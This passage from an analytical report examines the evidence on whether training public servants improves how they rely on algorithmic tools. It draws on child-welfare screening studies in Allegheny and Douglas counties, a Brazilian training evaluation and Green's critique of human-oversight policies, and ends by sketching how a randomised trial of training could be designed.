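That last figure measures a stated intention to use AI more, not actual behaviour. An employee could follow through on that intention and still copy a chatbot's mistakes into letters to the public. The ministry could test reliance by giving participants a short AI-written summary containing one error, together with the original document, and counting how many find the error.

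Fiji reportedly used case studies on checking AI summaries in a course in November 2026. Checking a summary against its source is good practice for checking a mark against a wage slip, because both require the official to open the original. The only result announced was that 40 public servants had completed the training, according to Fiji Sun's *Govt prepares civil service for AI* (2026). The government was still preparing its AI policy and competency framework for the civil service at the time, so it may still decide to assess more than completion.

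### Productivity in two Brazilian units

One evaluation from Brazil covers more than attendance and opinions. In *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Gomes (2026) describes a 20-hour course he designed and taught at the School of Government of the Federal District, which includes Brasília. In five classes, staff learned how generative AI works, how to write prompts, what the main platforms offer, what can go wrong and how to use AI in public service. Some classes were in a computer lab, where staff practised on tasks like those in their jobs.

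Staff from two units took the course. One unit handled disciplinary cases in the health department, and the other checked contracts and spending in the department of economic development. Staff used chatbots loaded with the relevant laws to help draft documents, and removed names and case numbers from anything they typed in. They did not have to decide whether to accept a score or recommended outcome, so the course is closer to the Greek webinars than to training for the council's model.

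Gomes compared each unit's official records for the year before it adopted his method with those for the first year afterwards.

| | Health, 2023 | Health, 2024 | Economic development, 2024 | Economic development, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 17.9 days | 14.7 days | 34 days | 17 days |
| Cases processed | 1,752 | 1,581 | 256 | 336 |
| Documents per case (each unit counts different types) | 2.77 | 2.78 | 0.98 | 1.25 |

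The second unit handled more cases in half the time and issued 122 technical reports instead of 66. The figures come from a government record system that others can check. Documents per case didn't fall in either unit, which is some evidence that staff didn't work faster by skipping steps.

But there was no comparison group, and training was only one of several changes. Gomes also took charge of each unit at the start of its cycle and reorganised how documents moved through it. He acknowledges that he can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the method. He rightly argues that similar gains in two units with different work make a coincidence less likely, but both units also got the same new manager, so we can't tell from the repeated result whether the course or the manager produced the gains.

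The paper also treats all of 2024 as the health unit's year under the method, even though he proposed the official course in June and the school approved it in July. The official course can't have affected the first half of that year, but he may have introduced parts of the method earlier. The health unit also processed about 10 percent fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023. A shorter queue could have reduced waiting times without any training.

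The second unit's increase also depends on the starting year. The unit issued an average of 6.8 technical reports a month in 2023 and 5.5 in 2024, so its 2025 total is 85 percent higher than in 2024 but only about 50 percent higher than in 2023. The increase is still large, but some of it may be a recovery from a poor 2024.

Gomes also claims that the health unit's faster processing freed enough capacity for about 352 more cases. To get this figure, Gomes multiplies the 3.26 days saved per case by 1,581 cases and divides the result by the new average time. But processing time includes all the time between the unit receiving a case and finishing it, even nights and days when nobody works on it, so reducing the time a case spends waiting doesn't free an equal amount of staff time.

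Even if the whole package caused the gains, the course might not have been responsible, because staff received a chatbot loaded with their unit's laws as well as lessons in using it. The paper's title attributes slow adoption to a lack of training. Supporting that claim would require comparing staff who had the tools and the course with staff who had only the tools.

The results give little information about whether staff relied too much on the AI. Staff had to review every AI-assisted draft, and in the second unit the drafter, a supervisor and the person signing the document each checked it. The health unit's report recorded no AI-related problems, which could mean that reviewers caught every mistake or that some went out unnoticed. The units could have roughly measured over-reliance by counting the errors reviewers caught and having someone else recheck a sample of finished documents.

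### Testing recall and testing reliance

An agency could also measure reliance at the end of a course, if it asks the right question. Suppose the council has taught its officers that the model can't read scanned letters. A recall question might be:

> Which of these can the model not use: (a) declared income, (b) number of jobs, or (c) scanned letters?

The answer is (c), and an officer who listened will get it right. To test whether she uses this knowledge, the council could instead ask her to decide a claim:

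> A childminder declares a profit of £900 a month. The model has marked her claim as containing an error. Her file contains a recent scanned letter from her accountant. The letter gives her profit for the past year as £10,800, and nothing else in the file contradicts it. Does the claim contain an error?

The letter supports her form, because £10,800 ÷ 12 = £900, and the officer should therefore override the mark. The officer should record one answer before seeing the mark and another after, as in the walkthroughs, so that the council can tell whether the model misled her.

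One claim isn't enough, because an officer who overrides every mark would also get it right. The council could therefore add a second version with the same mark, form and letter, plus a newer bank statement showing that the childminder has started looking after another child and makes £300 a month more than the letter suggests. In this version, her form is out of date and the mark is right. The table shows what each combination of final answers suggests about the officer.

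| Letter only | Letter and newer bank statement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No error | Error | She weighs the letter against the rest of the file |
| Error | Error | She follows the mark |
| No error | No error | She trusts any accountant's letter, or rejects every mark |
| Error | No error | She is guessing or has misread the file |

Any of these officers could have chosen (c) in the recall question. Someone who guessed would still get both claims in one pair right a quarter of the time, but would get all six claims in three pairs about different facts right only 1 time in 64.

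These questions take longer to write than a quiz, and someone has to check that the answers are correct. But officers can answer them by ticking a box, so even a webinar with a thousand people could include a few.

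## Whether training changes decisions at work

The council pays for training to improve the decisions officers make at work. An officer who decides both of the childminder's claims correctly on the last day of a course may decide differently a month later, when she has a queue of claims waiting and a manager counting her overrides.

### Four premises

The argument for training staff rests on four premises:

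1. Staff can learn where a system errs.
2. They carry this knowledge into their daily work.
3. They are free to act on it.
4. Outcomes improve when they depart from the system.

Laboratory results, such as the onboarding that helped people find traffic lights, give some support to the idea that staff can learn where a system makes mistakes. The other premises are about what happens in an office, so evidence from agencies tests them better.

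Training reduces errors only if officers apply the lessons at work, act on their doubts about the model, and judge those claims better than it does. An officer who always follows the council's model makes 20 errors in 100 claims, and fully applying the lessons about self-employed tenants and shared custody would remove 8 of them. Suppose that she applies the lessons to only half of the relevant claims and, expecting trouble, drops a quarter of the overrides she wants to make. If the gain shrinks in proportion, the course removes 8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 3 errors. If her own judgement on those claims is no better than the model's, it removes none.

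Researchers have studied staff using live systems in several child protection agencies. None of the field studies described here gave a course to some staff and withheld it from others, so they can't show what training adds. They can show whether staff use what they know, whether managers let them, and whether decisions improve when staff depart from a score. If the answer to any of these is no in a particular office, a better course won't help there.

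### From the course to daily work

Before Allegheny County launched its screening tool in 2016, it gave all its screening staff a three-hour training session. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the session explained what predictive risk modelling is, how the developers had built the model and how well it predicted. Learning this would not necessarily teach a screener when to doubt a score.

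When Kawakami and colleagues visited the office, the tool had been in use for about five years. Staff knew how to run it, but few knew which facts it used. The county had withheld this information because it worried that staff would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted.

Staff came up with their own theories instead. Screeners used to bet informally on what a score would be. They were right that a long list of past referrals tends to raise the score. They also believed that adding people to a report raises the score. Adding parents, victims or alleged perpetrators does, but adding children lowers it. One screener said that the allegations made no difference, then reran an old case with new allegations and saw the score go up. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 on a rerun when nothing seemed to have changed. Experiences like this led some staff to distrust the tool.

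These theories affected their work. One person believed that the type of allegation counted and was careful not to "go super crazy on allegations" when entering data, in case this raised the score unfairly. Staff also explained away some high scores as the result of repeated reports or a large family. Half-right beliefs about a system can therefore affect decisions as easily as correct ones, which is a good reason to teach staff the correct version. But the screeners rehearsed their theories every time they ran the tool, while staff who take a one-off course only practise what they learned if their work happens to require it.

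Staff also differ in what they knew before the system arrived. Cheng and Chouldechova analysed 28,736 Allegheny referrals from December 2016 to December 2019 in which staff could choose whether to investigate. Of the 76 screeners who handled them, 11 were senior staff who had also worked without the tool, 16 were junior staff who joined after its launch, and 49 were temporary or occasional workers. At the same displayed score, senior screeners recommended investigation more often than the others. Less experienced screeners followed the score more closely.

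Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of which children were maltreated, so they studied patterns of decisions and not their quality. Their results therefore can't show whether the junior screeners relied too much on the score. The senior screeners may have been too quick to investigate. The study also didn't vary training. The junior screeners joined too late for the launch session, but unlike their senior colleagues, they had also never screened referrals without a score, and the data can't separate the effects of these two differences. An agency worried about losing the skill of screening without a score could have new staff decide some cases with the score hidden, as in the walkthroughs.

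### Freedom to disagree

Allegheny supervisors can formally reject any score, but several screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure not to disagree with the tool "too often". An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. Staff didn't know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but they sensed that they had exceeded it in some months.

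Some participants said they sometimes followed a score against their own judgement. One said a screener would ask whether she really had to send someone to investigate when a referral had a high score but no safety concern. The participant would help her think it through, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

To override a mandatory screen-in, supervisors also had to write down a reason, a step the tool's designers had added to make people reflect. Staff found this tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When the county did reply to their feedback, they felt it mostly explained why the score was right. Some stopped sending feedback, and staff believed they now disagreed with the tool less often. A manager who saw only the falling override rate might think staff had learned to trust the tool.

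Staff also faced pressure to override high scores. Investigators complained to supervisors about cases that reached them only because of the high-risk protocol. Researchers watched one supervisor screen out a referral with a score of 13, partly to avoid burdening the investigators. A screener guessed that following every score would require at least 50 percent more caseworkers. Overrides made to spare colleagues look the same in the records as overrides based on facts the model lacks, but a course on the model's weaknesses would affect only the second kind.

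This evidence comes from 13 people in one office, and most of it is self-reported. The researchers watched screeners take 32 calls, but only seven of those led to a recommendation with the tool. The interviews can't show how often pressure changed a decision, or whether better-trained staff would have resisted it. They do show that some staff accepted a score even though they knew why they disagreed with it, so more knowledge wouldn't have helped them.

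### When staff are free and rarely change their minds

Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, seem to have found it easy to disregard a risk score. The county videotaped its screening meetings soon after it introduced a scoring tool, and randomly decided which teams could see the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 referrals, only some of which came with a score. Across all the meetings, caseworkers changed a decision in response to a high score just twice.

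This is partly because they could learn little from most scores. A child with a score below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of entering care within two years, and even a child with the top score of 20 had only a 35 percent chance. A team that already had a detailed allegation might reasonably have ignored a score of 12.

Two changed decisions therefore don't prove under-reliance, because a team that had already reached a sound decision had nothing to change. A score can also affect a discussion before anyone states a view. In the *Better Together?* trial, the teams' notes suggest that the score led them to talk more about recent changes in the family, which a count of changed decisions would miss. The Douglas County study randomised who saw the score, not who received training, so it can't show whether a course would have produced more changes or better ones. Trainers could still use the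 finding that caseworkers already look closely at extreme scores, since it suggests that caseworkers may mainly need practice in recognising the occasional extreme score that is wrong.

Even when a tool changes decisions, the effect may not last. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States that launched a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limit, the county's software could show the score to morning screening teams but not to afternoon ones. The teams had an hour to review up to four referrals.

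Using about 130,000 observations, each of one child on one referral, the researchers report that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals and moved some of the cases that teams took up onto a less intrusive track. They found no increase in investigations at higher risk levels. The effects shrank over time even though teams consulted the tool more. Staff may have learned to disregard the tool or absorbed its lessons. If they absorbed its lessons, they could have applied them in the afternoon sessions too, and the difference between morning and afternoon would have shrunk because staff had learned from the tool.

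The study's design is weaker than its size suggests. The abstract describes comparing how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch, but the researchers acknowledge in their limitations that this was impossible because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling the sessions apart before the launch. The main regressions use 6,845 observations and compare cases where the team used the tool with cases where it didn't, and teams partly chose whether to use it. In the version with the most controls, teams using the tool took up low-risk referrals about 9 percentage points less often, but the part of that estimate specific to low-risk referrals is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The raw figures point the other way, with morning teams taking up 48 percent of referrals after the launch and afternoon teams 37 percent.

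The colour of a score could affect whether teams investigated a referral, a smaller finding that may be more useful to trainers. The screen coloured each score from green to red. The county told teams to treat the score as one more piece of information, and didn't say what they should do for any colour. Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just on either side of each colour boundary, where the predicted risk was almost the same. Teams were more likely to investigate referrals just inside the red range than those just below it, in orange. Most of the other boundaries made no difference. A trainer could show staff two nearly identical referrals, one orange and one red, and ask them to justify treating the families differently.

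### Correcting scores that were wrong

To test whether staff improve on a system, researchers need cases where the system is wrong and staff don't know. A software fault in Allegheny County produced thousands of such cases. Database searches wrongly returned zero for some of the model's inputs, so the score staff saw often differed from the one the model should have produced.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, extended the earlier analysis of the fault to 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017. The displayed score was too low in 53 percent of them, correct in 22 percent and too high in 24 percent. Most errors were small, with only about a tenth of the scores off by more than five points.

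The clearest comparison comes from the mandatory flag, which requires staff to investigate a referral unless a supervisor approves an exception. The correct calculation would have flagged 2,849 referrals, but the screen showed the flag on only 891. Staff investigated the other 1,958 at about the same rate as the flagged ones. They would have investigated far fewer of those 1,958 if they had only followed the screen.

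The researchers also compared referrals with the same correct score, while allowing for the screener, the month and the type of allegation. When the screen showed too low a score, the odds that staff would investigate were about 1.7 times as high as when it showed the correct one. The fault probably tended to affect more serious cases, since a falsely low score is unlikely to have made staff more worried. Once staff investigated these referrals, the odds that the family would receive services, or that the county would reopen an old case, were about 2.8 times as high.

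This means the fault was not a clean experiment. Staff may have been responding to what the caller told them, without noticing anything wrong with the score. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that they followed the score blindly, and it suggests that their departures from it were mostly sensible.

Staff seem to have handled the opposite mistake less well. In 41 referrals, the screen wrongly showed a mandatory flag. Staff investigated these more often than similar referrals without a flag, and fewer of the investigations led to services. Because there were so few cases, Fogliato and colleagues treat this only as a hint of automation bias. It does fit later interviews, in which staff said the flag was the output they felt least free to reject.

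Nobody had trained the screeners to deal with the fault, because nobody knew about it. But they had access to the correct records, time to read at least some of them, and in many cases years of practice in screening without a score. Fogliato and colleagues wondered whether people hired after the launch would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for the wrong scores, which is mildly reassuring.

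This suggests that the council's officers may well be able to correct a model's mistakes, so it is worth teaching them where to look. But being able to open a wage slip probably matters more than the course. If the council showed officers only a summary of the claim to save time, it could lose more corrections than the training would add.

### Staff with a score and the score alone

An agency also needs to know whether staff using the score do better than the score alone. *Better Together?* reports a trial that couldn't test this directly, because legal and practical constraints ruled out letting an algorithm decide which families to investigate. The paper instead estimates the answer by calculating limits on how well the algorithm could have done without people, and by testing whether the teams would have done better by following the score a little more.

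The teams with the score probably protected children better and treated groups more fairly than the algorithm alone would have. The improvement over teams without the score was greatest for complicated referrals, including those where the teams had said they were unsure. Staff consulted the tool in at least 73 percent of the decisions where they could, though nobody required them to. The 21 percent fall in injury admissions is an experimental result, but the comparison with the algorithm alone is an estimate. That estimate is still the best evidence that letting staff depart from a score can improve outcomes.

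Haim and Vaithianathan, by contrast, calculate that a rule based on the score would have outperformed the average screener. They suggest that agencies consider requiring an investigation of every high-risk referral unless the team gives reasons not to investigate. Vaithianathan has led the development of such tools, including the one in the Colorado trial, so she has an interest in seeing staff follow them.

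The two conclusions rest on different measures, so they conflict less than they seem to. Haim and Vaithianathan measured how well decisions predicted removals from home, the outcome the model was built to predict. On that measure, a visit that gets a family help with food counts as a mistake if the child stays at home. *Better Together?* used hospital records, where the same visit could count as a success if it kept the child from harm. Requiring staff to give reasons for every exception would raise agreement with the score, but Allegheny had such a requirement, and it was part of what made staff feel unable to disagree.

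Staff involvement can also affect fairness. Fogliato and colleagues worked out what would have happened in Allegheny if the county had automatically investigated the highest-scoring referrals, with the same number of investigations overall. It would have investigated 66 percent of referrals involving a Black child and 51 percent of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 62 and 53 percent, a gap of 9 points.

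The gap had also been 9 points before the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer period with a different method and found that the gap narrowed. Both analyses found that the tool, as staff used it, didn't widen the gap, but neither can show how large a gap the children's actual circumstances would have justified.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Staff may follow a system's advice more readily when it fits what they already believe about a group of people, and average figures can hide this too. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call it selective adherence. For example, an officer might accept every mark against migrant tenants but check the wage slips of everyone else, and her overall override rate could still look normal.

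In three experiments in the Netherlands, people made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants followed advice from either source more often when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group.

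The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters after relying on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, people can learn to avoid selective adherence. But the experiment had no comparison group of civil servants untouched by the scandal, so other explanations remain possible. Officials may differ from the public, or they may have been more careful because they knew what a researcher might be looking for.

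These experiments didn't vary training or take place at work. In Allegheny County, Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that staff responded to scores differently depending on a child's race. An agency should still check whether its own overrides differ by group, because officers taught to override the model for "seasonal workers" could apply that lesson unevenly if they pictured a particular kind of worker. A trainer could test for this by giving officers two versions of a practice claim that differ only in the tenant's name.

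### Green's objection to human oversight

Some critics think that training officials to catch a system's mistakes is the wrong aim. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies depend on the untested assumption that people can do this job, and that the available evidence suggests they mostly can't.

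In an online experiment by Green and Chen, participants used a risk score to help predict how defendants would behave if released before trial. As Cheng and Chouldechova summarise it, participants predicted less accurately than the score alone and couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's. They also predicted higher risk for Black defendants than for white ones.

Green also argues that if a law requires a person to review each decision, an agency can adopt a faulty system and point to the reviewer as the safeguard. When the system harms someone, the blame falls on the official who missed the error, not on the managers who bought the system or the company that built it. Training could make this worse. A council that had sent its officers on a course could say they should have known better, even if it had given them only three minutes per claim.

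However, people have corrected a faulty system in practice. Allegheny's screeners made up for thousands of scores that were too low, and the Colorado teams probably did better with the score than the score would have done alone. These professionals could consult records and hear what a caller had said. Participants in online experiments are usually lay people with no information beyond what the algorithm has, so it isn't surprising that they add little. The novices who practised critical use also learned to draw on case narratives that the model lacked.

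Green could answer that the screeners succeeded under conditions that many policies don't guarantee. They had the correct records and the time to look at them, and many had learned the job without a score. Where the county made disagreeing harder by attaching a mandatory flag, there are signs that they went along with mistakes. Their success doesn't justify concluding that any official with a certificate can oversee any system.

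The evidence from Allegheny counts against the strong claim that people can't oversee an algorithm, but it supports the criticism of policies that assume oversight will work. The argument about blame doesn't depend on how capable people are. An officer who catches 8 of the model's 20 mistakes has done useful work, but the council is still responsible for the other 12 because it chose the model and decided how much time she had for each claim.

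Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the human oversight they plan will work. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. He isn't proposing full automation, so his plan avoids the fair objection that removing the official would leave nobody to notice errors. An agency that relied on training as part of its oversight would have to show that the training changes what staff do.

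### What a trial of training would need

The field studies compared many things, but not trained and untrained staff.

| Study | Evidence | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Kawakami and colleagues | 13 screeners and supervisors | Nothing by design |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 10,946 referrals after launch | Whether the displayed score was right |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | 76 screeners, 28,736 referrals | Experience before the tool |
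| *Better Together?* | 4,681 children | Access to the score, at random |
| Eiermann and colleagues | 41 meetings, 207 referrals | Access to the score, at random |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | About 130,000 observations, 6,845 in the main regressions | Access to the score by time of day, and use of it |

A council that wanted to fill this gap in the evidence would have to assign the training at random, and it should assign whole teams because colleagues talk. Allegheny's screeners discussed scores across an open office, and one said they were practically sitting on each other's laps. If only half of them had taken a course, the other half would have heard about it, making the two groups harder to compare.

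The teams that don't take the course should receive something else that takes as long, such as a general briefing on how the model works. Otherwise, the council couldn't tell whether the cases had helped or staff had just been reminded that the model makes mistakes. A few months later, officers in both groups would decide closed claims whose answers are settled, mixed in with their ordinary work. They would record a first judgement before seeing the model's mark.

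Such a trial needs more claims than one might expect. Suppose the council hopes that the course will raise relative self-reliance, the share of right answers that officers keep when the model is wrong, from 0.40 to 0.60. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, it needs roughly this many relevant decisions in each group:

7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 94

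The constant 7.84 follows from those two percentages. Only about 10 in every 100 claims are relevant, because the officer has to be right at first and the model wrong. Each group would therefore have to decide about 940 claims, or about 40 for each of 24 officers. The true number is higher, because decisions by the same officer or the same team tend to be similar. Several councils that use the same model could share the work.

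They should also count how often officers reject correct marks, and compare the test results with the same officers' decisions on live claims. If trained officers did well on the test claims but still accepted wrong marks on live ones, the councils would know to look at workloads and override rules before paying for another course.
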